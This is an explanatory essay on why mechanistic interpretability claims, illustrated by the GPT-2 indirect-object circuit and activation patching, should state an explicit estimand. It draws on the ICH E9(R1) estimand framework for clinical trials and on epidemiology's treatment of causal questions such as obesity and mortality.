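# Stating estimands for mechanistic interpretability claims before choosing methods

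## Circuit claims and how they are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its results are usually claims about parts of the network, for example that one part detects a repeated word, that another copies a name, or that a few dozen together complete a certain kind of sentence. Researchers test these claims by intervention, which means changing a part's output, letting the rest of the network run, and seeing what happens to the answer. In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to learn, fixed before choosing a method for learning it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that most interpretability papers do not state one explicitly.

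Two teams could measure different effects of the same attention head, both report their measurements correctly, and both write that "head 9.9 implements name copying". Head 9.9 is a small part of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. One team might remove the head's contribution from a run in which the model has the right name, and find that the answer barely weakens. The other might insert the same contribution into a run that lacks the name, and find that much of the answer comes back. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests on the same 1,000 pairs of prompts. On the paper's scale, removal weakened the answer by 0.294 and insertion strengthened it by 2.575. The head ranks twelfth of 144 by removal and first by insertion. The 95% confidence intervals extend less than 0.1 either side of the estimates, so sampling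 noise doesn't explain the gap.

### The parts of the network

GPT-2 small processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each of the twelve layers in turn reads the stream, computes a result and adds it back. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, a change to one component can affect everything downstream, while much of the other information bypasses that component unchanged.

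Each layer contains twelve attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, reads the stream there in proportion to the weights, and writes a transformed version of what it read to the current position. The MLP transforms the stream at each position separately. "Head 9.9" means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero. After the last layer, the network turns the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

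Besides heads and MLP layers, a component can be a single neuron, a whole layer, or a direction that combines many neurons, so long as an experimenter can intervene on it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys studies that intervene on these other units.

### The indirect object task and its circuit

The best-known circuit claim about a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple procedure solves this task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with common first names, places and objects, and asked which attention heads carry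 out something like that procedure.

The model's measured skill at the task also depends on the measure used. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, yet the right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model and task. Circuit studies mostly use the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It averaged 3.56 in Wang and colleagues' data.

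Their circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. The roles below are the ones they propose.

| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" onto the token after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send the same signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
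| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

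The evidence is stronger for some groups of heads than for others. Wang and colleagues say they omitted some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. They also chose the eight backup heads by an effect-size threshold, and only four of the eight closely resemble name movers.

Wang and colleagues altered only each name mover's direct path to the output and found that these heads increase the logit difference. On average, the heads put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. The researchers also tested copying without intervening on the model as it processed a sentence. They took the residual stream at a name token, just after the first MLP layer, and multiplied it by the matrix that determines what the head writes. They then converted the result to logits and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases for each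 of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This rate is a third, distinct quantity that one could attach to the claim "head 9.9 implements name copying". It measures what the head would write if it attended to a name, whether or not the model's answer depends on it.

GPT-2 small is tiny and old by 2026 standards, but the IOI circuit is still used as a test case because so many people have worked on it and because the original experiments knocked out groups of heads together as well as one at a time.

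### One prompt pair, two runs

Activation patching runs a model on one prompt but replaces a component's output with the output it had on another prompt. The clean prompt shows the behaviour being studied, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The counterfactual prompt, which many papers call "corrupted", changes a detail that the behaviour depends on. Wang and colleagues used the same template with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". This prompt has no right answer because none of the names repeats.

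A noising run on head 9.9 starts by running the model on the Gary-and-Nora prompt and saving the head's output. The model then runs on the clean Mary-and-John prompt, with the saved output replacing the head's own, so every later component works from the altered stream. This changes the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The head's score is the drop in that difference from an untouched run on the clean prompt. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report an average score of 0.294 over 1,000 such prompt pairs.

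Denoising swaps the prompts. It runs the model on the Gary-and-Nora prompt and replaces head 9.9's output with the output saved from the Mary-and-John prompt. The measured quantity is still "Mary" minus "John", but neither name appears in the Gary-and-Nora prompt, so before the patch there is little to favour either one. The patch raises the difference by 2.575 on average.

The numbers differ because the rest of the network processes a different prompt in each run. In the noising run it processes the clean prompt, so other heads still carry "Mary" to the output, and some later heads change what they do to compensate for the loss, which is known as self-repair. In the denoising run, only head 9.9 has any trace of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the asymmetry with logic gates. If component C produces the answer when either A or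 B supplies its input, noising A alone does nothing, because B is still there, while denoising A alone restores the answer. If C needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the answer, and denoising either one alone does not restore it. Their rule of thumb is that noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. A claim that a component "implements" a behaviour could mean either.

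Researchers also choose the counterfactual prompt, and patching only detects components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that deal with the language. In IOI, swapping the order of Mary and John changes the position of the correct name but not the name itself, whereas using three new names changes the names and removes the repetition.

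They recommend the logit difference as the measure for most patching work. Components' contributions to it are nearly additive, unlike their contributions to probabilities, and a component that raises both names' logits equally doesn't affect it. A known weakness is that a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong name's logit, which increases the difference and looks like an improvement.

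### Testing a whole circuit

To test whether 26 heads are enough to produce a behaviour, researchers keep the proposed circuit, ablate everything outside it, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They call the result the circuit's faithfulness. Patching one head provides little evidence about whether all 26 are enough.

Ablation means replacing a component's output with a stand-in that carries no useful information about the prompt. The simplest stand-in is zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they replaced each output with its average over the three-name prompts of the same template. This removes information that varies between prompts, such as which name a head was carrying, but keeps what stays constant, such as that it was carrying a name. Another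 option is to use the output from a single counterfactual prompt, which is noising applied to many components at once.

Wang and colleagues test the circuit by running the model on clean prompts with some of the heads' outputs replaced by their averages. They replace the outputs of every head outside the circuit, and those of the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit gives them no role. They then average the logit difference over many prompts, which gives F(C) for the circuit and F(M) for the intact model. They found |F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46, against F(M) = 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance.

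The 87% score is for 26 attention heads plus all the MLP layers, which keep running throughout the test. The task depends on those layers. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the MLP layers after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, which means that the model preferred the wrong name.

A good score also does not single out one circuit. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller version with 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers, and it came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit they were proposing. They still preferred the larger circuit because it includes the backup heads. When all three name movers are knocked out, the full model loses only 5% of its logit difference because the backup heads compensate, which the smaller circuit cannot reproduce. They therefore added a second requirement, completeness, which means that the circuit and model should still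 match when the same heads are knocked out of both. The 26-head circuit did well when they chose those heads at random or by group, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads for which the circuit and model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly as large as the original effect.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that make up any ablation test of this kind:

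- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them, or whole paths
- what to put in their place
- at which token positions
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a counterfactual one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

In a comparison of seven well-known studies, no two made all six choices the same way. Researchers must also choose how to measure the output.

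### Estimand, estimator, estimate

A phrase like "the effect of head 9.9" doesn't distinguish between an estimand, an estimator, an estimate and identification, which statistics treats separately. Consider a commuter who wants to know how much time the bus saves over cycling. Her estimand could be the average journey time if she cycled every working day this year, minus the average if she took the bus every working day. Her estimator is the procedure of logging each trip for two months and subtracting one average from the other. Her estimate is the result, say six minutes. The estimand is identified if the log, together with stated assumptions, determines its value. If she cycles only on dry days, it isn't identified, however long she keeps the log, unless she assumes that rain doesn't affect either journey time. A neighbour who cares only about the slowest day of the month has a different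 estimand, so even a careful estimate of the average difference wouldn't answer the neighbour's question.

Joshi and colleagues apply the same vocabulary to interpretability, and note that questions such as "What does this head do?" do not state their target. In the denoising experiment, the target is the average rise in the Mary-minus-John logit difference, over prompt pairs of a stated kind, when head 9.9 alone takes its clean value in a counterfactual run. The estimator is an average over 1,000 sampled pairs, and the estimate is 2.575. The noising figure of 0.294 estimates a different quantity. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, generalizes this approach by writing every reported score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions; changing either distribution changes the claim.

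Testing causal claims is in one respect much easier in interpretability than in medicine, because the same network can be run on the same input with and without an intervention. A patient cannot both take a drug and go without it over the same weeks, so researchers observe one outcome per patient and must infer the other from different people. Asiaee notes that a network's output is fully determined once the input and the intervention are fixed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of self-repair, treats the network's graph of computations as its causal graph, which the experimenter can inspect in full. One can run the Mary-and-John prompt through the intact network, then with head 9.9's output set to zero, then with that output replaced by its values from a hundred different counterfactual prompts, and compare the results. The contrast with patients is an inference from these facts, but a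 fairly safe one. For any quantity that such runs define, identification is nearly automatic, and using more prompts reduces sampling error. Much of the difficulty lies earlier, in deciding which of the many computable quantities "implements name copying" refers to.

Identification becomes hard again when the claim goes beyond the runs. Joshi and colleagues point out that patching can show that a set of components shifts the output, but not that the set is *the* mechanism, since other sets may do as well. Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position* that "Validation is not identification." For the IOI circuit, for example, a set of 13 heads and a set of 26 heads both pass the faithfulness test, so passing the test doesn't establish which set is the circuit.

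## How clinical trials came to define the effect before the analysis

In medicine, "the effect of the drug" turned out to be as ambiguous as "the effect of head 9.9". In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a drug or a comparison such as a placebo, so that the two groups start out alike on average. But only the assignment is random. Afterwards, some patients stop taking the drug because of side effects, some need other medicines, and some die before anyone can measure the outcome. For a long time, statisticians treated these patients as a problem for the analysis, usually as missing data.

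A disagreement over dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug, was about how to handle such patients. The outcome was the change over 24 weeks in HbA1c, a blood marker of average sugar levels in recent months. Some patients took rescue medication, an additional treatment for those not doing well enough on the assigned one. The sponsor (the company behind the trial) excluded all measurements taken after a patient started rescue medication, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included them. According to the reconstruction in *How the ICH E9 addendum around estimands may impact our clinical trials* (Bretz, 2017), the sponsor wanted to estimate the effect dapagliflozin would have had if no patient had received rescue medication, while the FDA was comparing dapagliflozin plus rescue with control plus rescue. Those are different quantities, so better statistics could not have settled the argument.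 Bretz, a Novartis statistician who sat on the working group for the later guideline on estimands, adds that people had not recognized that some of the "missing data" were not missing.

### From missing data to estimands

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common standards, issued its E9 guideline on statistical principles for clinical trials in 1998. E9 introduced the intention-to-treat principle, under which researchers follow up all patients and analyse them in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they took the treatment. Ratitch, Bell and colleagues (2019), in *Choosing Estimands in Clinical Trials*, point out that the principle covers both which patients to include and which data to use from each, but that the original focus was mainly on which patients to include. A research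 team could therefore keep every patient in the analysis while discarding some of their measurements.

Cro, Kahan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are*, give an example from a trial of baricitinib for atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema. The investigators treated outcomes as missing if they were recorded after a patient stopped treatment or received rescue therapy. Their statistical model then filled in those outcomes as though the patients had stayed on treatment without rescue. Because the analysis included all participants in their assigned groups, a reader might assume instead that the result described the drug's effect in routine practice.

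A cruder way to fill the gaps was last observation carried forward, which uses a patient's last available measurement as the final result. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) advised against making this the primary method unless its assumptions were scientifically justified. The Council's panel also recommended that every trial protocol, the plan researchers write before a trial, define the "causal estimands of primary interest", and that researchers settle on these before selecting a design. The panel distinguished between patients who stop treatment and patients who are left out of the analysis because nobody records their outcome. It accepted that many patients may stop treatment for good reasons, but it saw very little reason for many outcomes to go unrecorded and wanted researchers to keep measuring people who had stopped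 treatment.

The advice on estimands took hold slowly. Ratitch and colleagues write that discussion still centred on missing data, and that habitual choices of analysis still determined what a trial estimated. Readers could only infer the estimand from the method. Morgan (2015) reports that the ICH's steering committee endorsed a concept paper for an addendum to E9 in October 2014. A draft followed in August 2017, and the European regulator EMA collected comments on it, including a request to separate the idea of an estimand further from that of missing data. The ICH adopted the final text, E9(R1), in November 2019.

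The FDA issued *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* in May 2021 as guidance headed "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations", and it allows sponsors to use another approach that satisfies the law. Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024), in *The estimands framework*, describe a stricter position than the FDA's guidance does, listing the US with Europe, Canada, China and others as places whose regulators now require estimands in applications.

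### Question first, analysis later

ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) sets out an order for planning a trial. Researchers state the question, turn it into an estimand, design the trial and its data collection around that estimand, and choose an estimator. They then run sensitivity analyses to check how much the estimate depends on the estimator's assumptions.

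Kahan and colleagues illustrate how to define an effect before the analysis with a simplified account of ASCOT, a trial of the drug triamcinolone during eye surgery after an injury. The question was whether adding the drug to standard surgery improves sight. The estimand was the difference in the proportion of patients whose score on a letter chart improved by at least 10 points over six months, regardless of whether they switched groups or used other treatments. The researchers must therefore measure patients who depart from their assigned treatment and include them in the analysis. The estimated difference was 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.6 to 15.6. Some outcomes were missing, so the investigators repeated the analysis under other assumptions about the missing values and reached the same conclusion.

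A trial of cabazitaxel, a treatment for metastatic prostate cancer, shows what can happen when investigators choose the analysis before defining the effect. They stopped collecting quality-of-life data once a patient's disease progressed, then fitted a standard model for repeated measurements, which implicitly fills in the missing values. The result was a benefit of 0.08 on a quality-of-life scale. In *Estimands in published protocols of randomised trials*, Kahan, Morris and colleagues (2021) show that this is the expected effect in a setting where patients never get worse and never die. Some readers may want to know that effect, but most would not take the result to mean this.

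In this scheme, a sensitivity analysis must target the same estimand as the main analysis, because answering a different question doesn't show whether the original answer is robust. Cro and colleagues found 112 trials that also estimated an effect with intercurrent events handled differently. In 63 of them, the researchers wrongly presented this estimate as addressing the original question, for instance by calling it a sensitivity analysis.

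ICH expects researchers to go back and forth between defining the estimand and choosing the analysis. They should agree that they can estimate a quantity reliably before they commit to it, and if they can't, they may need to choose another estimand. But ICH rules out choosing a question by default because it suits the available data or a favourite method.

### The five attributes

ICH defines an estimand by five attributes. The right-hand column below gives them for a hypothetical diabetes trial, which is also the example for comparing the strategies for rescue medication.

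| Attribute | What researchers specify | Invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment conditions | The treatments under comparison, with any background or additional treatment that belongs to them | A new drug or a placebo for 24 weeks |
| Population | The patients the question is about | Adults with type 2 diabetes and poorly controlled blood sugar |
| Variable | The outcome for each patient | Change in a blood-sugar marker from the start to week 24, in percentage points |
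| Intercurrent events | Events after the start of treatment that affect what the outcome means or whether it exists, and a strategy for each | Use of rescue medication, strategy not yet chosen |
| Summary measure | How to turn the individual outcomes into one comparison | Mean change on the drug minus mean change on the placebo |

Bretz's slides on the 2017 draft list only four attributes. The final text lists the treatment conditions separately, which makes sense because much of the ambiguity is there. "The drug" might mean the drug alone, the drug with a background therapy at whatever dose the patient needs, or the drug followed by anything the doctor later prescribes. ICH notes that a precise description of the treatment can already settle how to handle some events. If the treatment is "drug A plus background therapy B, dosed as required", a change in the dose of B is part of the treatment.

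### An intercurrent event is not missing data

Suppose a patient in the invented trial stops taking the drug in week 10 but still has the blood test in week 24. Stopping the drug is an intercurrent event, and no data are missing. Another patient takes every tablet, moves to another city and never has the test. Her result is missing, but there was no intercurrent event. A third patient dies in week 15. Death is an intercurrent event, and ICH does not generally regard the week-24 result as missing, because no such result exists.

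Researchers handle intercurrent events when they define the estimand and missing data when they choose the analysis. They can't tell which data are missing until they have defined the estimand. Suppose a patient takes rescue medication and a later blood sugar measurement is lost. That measurement is missing data if the question is about blood sugar regardless of rescue medication. If the question is about blood sugar without rescue medication, the measurement wouldn't have been directly relevant, and the researchers need another way to estimate what the patient's result would have been.

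ICH also draws a contrast in attitude. Missing data are a defect, and researchers should try to prevent them. Intercurrent events often happen in ordinary practice as well, so a trial team that goes to unusual lengths to prevent them may end up with a result that doesn't carry over to ordinary patients. (A network's self-repair after an ablation resembles such an event, but that is an analogy and no part of the addendum.)

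### Five strategies, one trial

All the figures for the diabetes trial are invented. In it, 10% of patients on the drug take rescue medication, compared with 40% of those on the placebo. A negative number means the blood-sugar marker fell, which is good.

| Patients | Share of their group | Mean change in the trial | Mean change if rescue medication were unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, no rescue | 90% | −1.0 | −1.0 |
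| Drug, rescue | 10% | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Placebo, no rescue | 60% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Placebo, rescue | 40% | −0.8 | +0.2 |

Real researchers would not have the last column's figures for the rescued patients.

Under a treatment policy strategy, researchers use every patient's outcome whether or not the event occurred. The clinical question is how much starting patients on the drug rather than the placebo lowers the marker when rescue medication is available to those who need it. The drug group averages −1.0 and the placebo group averages 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × (−0.8) = −0.44, so the difference is −0.56. It is fairly small because 40% of the placebo group took rescue medication. This strategy doesn't work for death, because there is no outcome to use afterward.

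A hypothetical strategy defines the effect as it would be if the event did not happen. Here, that is how much more the drug would lower the marker than placebo if no rescue medication were available. The drug group would average 0.9 × (−1.0) + 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.92, and the placebo group 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.04, so the difference is −0.88. This effect is more than 50% larger than the treatment policy figure for the same drug and patients.

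ICH wants researchers to specify the hypothetical scenario precisely. "If the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient doesn't need it. Kahan and colleagues make a similar point about patients who stop an asthma drug because it gives them headaches. One can imagine them staying on the drug with a painkiller, at a lower dose, or despite the headaches, and the outcomes could differ each time. ICH doubts that regulators should care about a scenario in which patients keep taking a drug despite an adverse reaction, but a scenario without rescue medication may well be of interest.

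With a composite strategy, the event becomes part of the outcome. Suppose researchers count a patient as a success if the marker falls by at least 0.5 points without rescue medication, and anyone who needs rescue as a failure. The question is then how many more patients reach the target unaided on the drug than on the placebo. If two-thirds of the unrescued drug patients and one-sixth of the unrescued placebo patients reach the target (both figures are invented), the success rates among all patients are 60% and 10%, a difference of 50 percentage points.

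A composite outcome can be a number as well as a yes or no. Researchers could still compare average changes but score every rescued patient as having no change, which gives −0.90 on the drug, −0.12 on the placebo and a difference of −0.78. If they score rescue as a worsening of 0.5, the difference becomes −0.93. Each score defines a different estimand, and researchers have to defend their choice on clinical grounds.

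A while on treatment strategy uses outcomes only up to the event, so here it compares the drug and the placebo for as long as patients manage without rescue medication. If the last reading before rescue averaged 0.0 on the drug and +0.1 on the placebo (invented again), the group means are −0.90 and −0.08 and the difference is −0.82. Its weakness is that the readings come from different times. Placebo patients tend to need rescue sooner or more often, so more of their readings are early, and in a disease that worsens over time this alone could make one treatment look better. The strategy suits palliative care, where doctors may want to know how a treatment affected patients' symptoms while they were alive.

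The principal stratum strategy restricts the population to patients defined by whether the event would happen to them. For example, the estimand can be the effect in patients who would not need rescue medication on either treatment. Comparing the unrescued drug patients with the unrescued placebo patients gives −1.0 − (−0.2) = −0.8, but this can differ from the effect in the stratum because the two groups contain different kinds of people. Suppose that everyone who would need rescue on the drug would also need it on the placebo. Then 60% of patients would never need it, 10% would need it either way, and 30% would need it only on the placebo. The unrescued placebo patients all come from the 60%, while the unrescued drug patients are a mixture of the 60% and the 30%, and nobody can tell which of them belong to which group. If the 30% average −0.7 on the drug, the 60% must average −1.15 for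 the mixture to average −1.0. The effect in the stratum is then −1.15 − (−0.2) = −0.95.

A trial may need more than one strategy. FLO-ELA, another of Kahan and colleagues' examples, compares two ways of giving fluids during emergency bowel surgery. Sometimes surgeons cancel the operation after the patient has entered the trial. The fluids can't help a patient who has no operation, so the investigators chose the principal stratum of patients who would have surgery under either assignment. For mistakes in following the fluid-monitoring procedure, the investigators chose treatment policy, since staff will also make such mistakes in ordinary practice.

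*Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Fang and Jin, 2025) finds that E9(R1) gives little guidance on outcomes such as time until death from cancer, and adds a sixth strategy to the original five for events that prevent the outcome from ever occurring. *Interpreting the Estimand Framework From a Causal Inference Perspective* (Zeng, 2026) objects that the attributes don't define a causal effect without a formula.

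### What each strategy costs

If no data are missing, researchers need few assumptions to estimate treatment policy, composite and while-on-treatment effects from a randomized trial. Kahan and colleagues explain that hypothetical and principal stratum effects are harder to estimate because they depend on facts that the trial data don't contain. In the invented trial, those facts are the −0.2 and +0.2 in the last column of the table, or which unrescued drug patients belong to the 60%.

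Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without the event from similar patients who didn't experience it. *Weakening Assumptions in the Evaluation of Treatment Effects in Longitudinal Randomized Trials* (Baklicharov, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt, 2025) describes how a trial's own rules can make this impossible. If the protocol requires rescue medication for every patient whose blood sugar passes a certain level, no patients above that level go without it, so there is no one to compare them with. The data then don't identify the hypothetical effect, however large the trial.

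The treatment policy effect is easier to estimate, but it can mislead anyone who mistakes it for the effect of the drug alone. Baklicharov and colleagues note that a beneficial treatment may look harmful if patients in the control group deteriorate more often and therefore switch to a rescue treatment that works.

The choice of estimand also affects results in real trials. Cro and colleagues cite one that compared once-weekly with once-daily insulin. The estimated difference in HbA1c was −0.18 percentage points (P = 0.08) assuming everyone kept to the treatment and took nothing else, and −0.09 (P = 0.35) regardless of what they took. The choice halved the estimate, though neither result was statistically significant.

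### How often trials state the estimand

Reviewers have checked published trials for all five attributes. They record each attribute as stated, as inferable if a statistician could work it out from the methods, or as not inferable. An estimand counts as inferable only if every attribute is either stated or inferable.

In a 2021 review, Kahan and colleagues read the 50 most recent eligible protocols in *Trials* and *BMJ Open* in October 2020. Cro and colleagues examined 255 reports of trial results published in six leading general medical journals in 2020. *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials* (Bi, Copas and Kahan, 2026) reviewed 73 reports from October 2023 to January 2024. Cluster trials randomize whole groups, such as clinics or schools, instead of individuals.

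| Review | Documents | Estimand fully stated | Inferable | Not inferable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 50 protocols, 2020 | 0 | 26% | 74% |
| Cro and colleagues | 255 trial reports, 2020 | 0 | 46% | 54% |
| Bi and colleagues | 73 cluster trial reports, 2023–24 | 0 | 49% | 51% |

All 50 protocols stated the outcome, but the reviewers couldn't work out the population in 36% of them, the summary measure in 34%, or how intercurrent events would be handled in 60%. Intercurrent events were also the main problem in the published results. Cro and colleagues found such events in 95% of the trials, but could tell how all of them had been handled in only about half. Of these, 77% used a treatment policy strategy for all of them.

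Deaths caused particular confusion. Of 24 trials in which some patients died, 19 estimated the effect as if nobody had. When researchers leave patients who died out of the analysis, a reader can't tell whether they mean the effect if nobody had died or the effect in patients who would have survived.

Even the 46% is generous, because the reviewers who inferred the estimands were experienced trial statisticians. Cro and colleagues expect doctors and patients to succeed less often. The reviewers also could not know whether the estimand they inferred was the one the investigators had wanted.

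The rise from 46% to 49% is not evidence of progress, because Cro and colleagues excluded cluster trials and Bi and colleagues looked only at them. Most of the cluster trials tested psychological, behavioural or educational programmes, unlike the drug trials for which regulators wrote E9(R1). Cluster trials also raise additional questions, such as whether a large clinic should count for more than a small one. When the answers to these questions were included in the estimand, Bi and colleagues could work it out in just 21% of the reports. The safest reading is that stating estimands was still not common practice in this part of the literature as late as January 2024. A consensus extension of the addendum for cluster trials appeared only in May 2026.

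Commercial drug trials may be doing better. Cro and colleagues obtained a protocol or analysis plan for 231 of their 255 trials, and 18 of these used the word "estimand". Sixteen of the 18 had a commercial sponsor, although commercial sponsors ran only 36% of the trials in the review. This would be expected if regulators press for estimands more than journals do. But only four of the 231 defined the primary estimand completely, and none of the four published articles told readers where to find the definition.

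The case for the framework rests mostly on argument and examples. The insulin trial shows that two estimands can give different answers from the same patients, and the reviews show that readers often can't tell which estimand a trial used. Kahan and colleagues' 2024 primer uses trials such as FLO-ELA and ASCOT to explain how a stated estimand would help. None of this work compares trials that stated an estimand with similar trials that did not, so it doesn't test whether doctors understood the results better or regulators and sponsors had fewer disputes. An estimand stated in advance may also fail to cover every event that occurs. In Cro and colleagues' sample, 14 trials had planned how to handle at least one kind of intercurrent event, and in eight trials patients had events that the planned estimand left out.

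## What epidemiology requires of a causal question

Researchers assign the treatments in a clinical trial, but epidemiologists often study things that nobody assigned, such as body weight or the hormones a woman takes after menopause. They have no trial protocol that defines "the effect of A", so they have had to work out what a causal question must specify before it has an answer.

### Potential outcomes and consistency

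*The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes the most popular approach, which starts from two imagined outcomes for each patient. Y¹ is the outcome she would have on a new drug, and Y⁰ is the outcome she would have on the control. The drug's effect on her is Y¹ − Y⁰. Nobody can observe this difference, because she gets only one of the two treatments. But under three conditions, researchers can estimate the average effect in a population, E[Y¹] − E[Y⁰], where E means the average.

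Exchangeability means that the treatment patients get is unrelated to their potential outcomes. Positivity means that every patient has some chance of getting either treatment. Consistency means that the observed outcome of a patient who gets treatment *a* is her potential outcome under *a*.

Random assignment ensures exchangeability and positivity. In an invented example without it, doctors give a drug to 80 of 100 severely ill patients and 20 of 100 mildly ill ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover with the drug and 30% without it. Among mild cases, 90% recover with it and 70% without. The drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in both groups, yet only 58 of the 100 treated patients recover, compared with 62 of the 100 untreated ones, because doctors gave the drug mostly to sicker people. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication.

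If severity is the only such difference between the treated and the untreated, researchers can correct for it. Renson, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Pulling back the curtain*, write the correction for the untreated average as E(Y⁰) = E(E(Y | W, A = 0)), where W is the measured characteristics, here severity, and A = 0 marks untreated patients. The left side is the recovery rate if nobody took the drug. The right side uses only observed data. It takes the untreated patients' recovery rate at each level of severity and averages those rates over all 200 patients, which gives 50%. The same calculation for the drug gives 70%, so the difference is the correct 20 percentage points.

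Consistency can look like a tautology beside the other two conditions. It becomes a real restriction when one label covers several treatments.

### Does obesity shorten life?

Many observational studies have estimated a strong effect of obesity on mortality. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argue that these studies violate consistency. The studies compare people who differ in body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, without specifying how anyone's BMI would change. Different ways of changing it may lead to different mortality, even if they bring the same person to the same BMI.

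How long a man with a BMI of 32 would live if his BMI were 22 depends on how he lost the weight. In this invented example, he might live to 84 if he dieted, to 82 if he had surgery, and to 66 if he lost the weight because he had cancer. "His outcome at a BMI of 22" therefore has at least three values. A study that averages over people with a BMI of 22 mixes the routes in whatever proportions its sample contains, so a sample with more illness would give a different answer.

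Hernán and Taubman add that the problem affects the other two conditions. To make thin and heavy people comparable, researchers have to adjust for whatever led people to each weight, and they can't list those factors without knowing the routes. They also can't check that everyone had some chance of each treatment without saying what the treatments are.

Not all epidemiologists accept the argument. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that obesity, high blood pressure and carrying a BRCA1 mutation would no longer count as causes, a departure from the field's successful past practice. Epidemiologists would then study only interventions, and could not say that obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year without naming a way of reducing obesity. The objection seems right about the general claim that obesity kills, since a person can reasonably believe this without having a weight-loss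 programme in mind. But it is weaker for the number, because if surgery and exercise would prevent different numbers of deaths, the figure of 100,000 is undefined until epidemiologists specify one of them or some mixture.

Researchers also have to decide how precisely to specify an intervention. Exercise could mean swimming or running, and running could mean any distance. They can stop adding detail once the remaining versions would lead to about the same outcome, which is a judgement about the subject that other people can dispute.

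### Three ways of removing a head

"Removing head 9.9" has the same defect as "having a BMI of 22". For a single Mary-and-John prompt, zeroing the head's output, averaging it and swapping in the output from another prompt define three potential outcomes, each a logit difference, and there is no general reason for them to be equal. Swapping alone has as many versions as there are prompts to swap from. (The comparison with obesity is an analogy, since Hernán and Taubman write only about people.)

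The analogy fails in one respect. An epidemiologist usually can't see how each person in a cohort reached a given weight, but an interpretability researcher chose the replacement and has it in the code, so consistency holds for any operation that the code fully describes. Ambiguity arises when the researcher writes "we removed the head" or when a reader compares two papers that removed heads differently.

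### Writing the protocol for a trial that nobody runs

To make these details explicit, Hernán and Robins (2016) propose in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* that observational analysis be treated as an attempt to copy the randomized experiment that would answer the question, which they call the target trial. Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues (2025) divide the work into two steps in *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data*, first writing the protocol of that trial and then using the observational data to imitate it.

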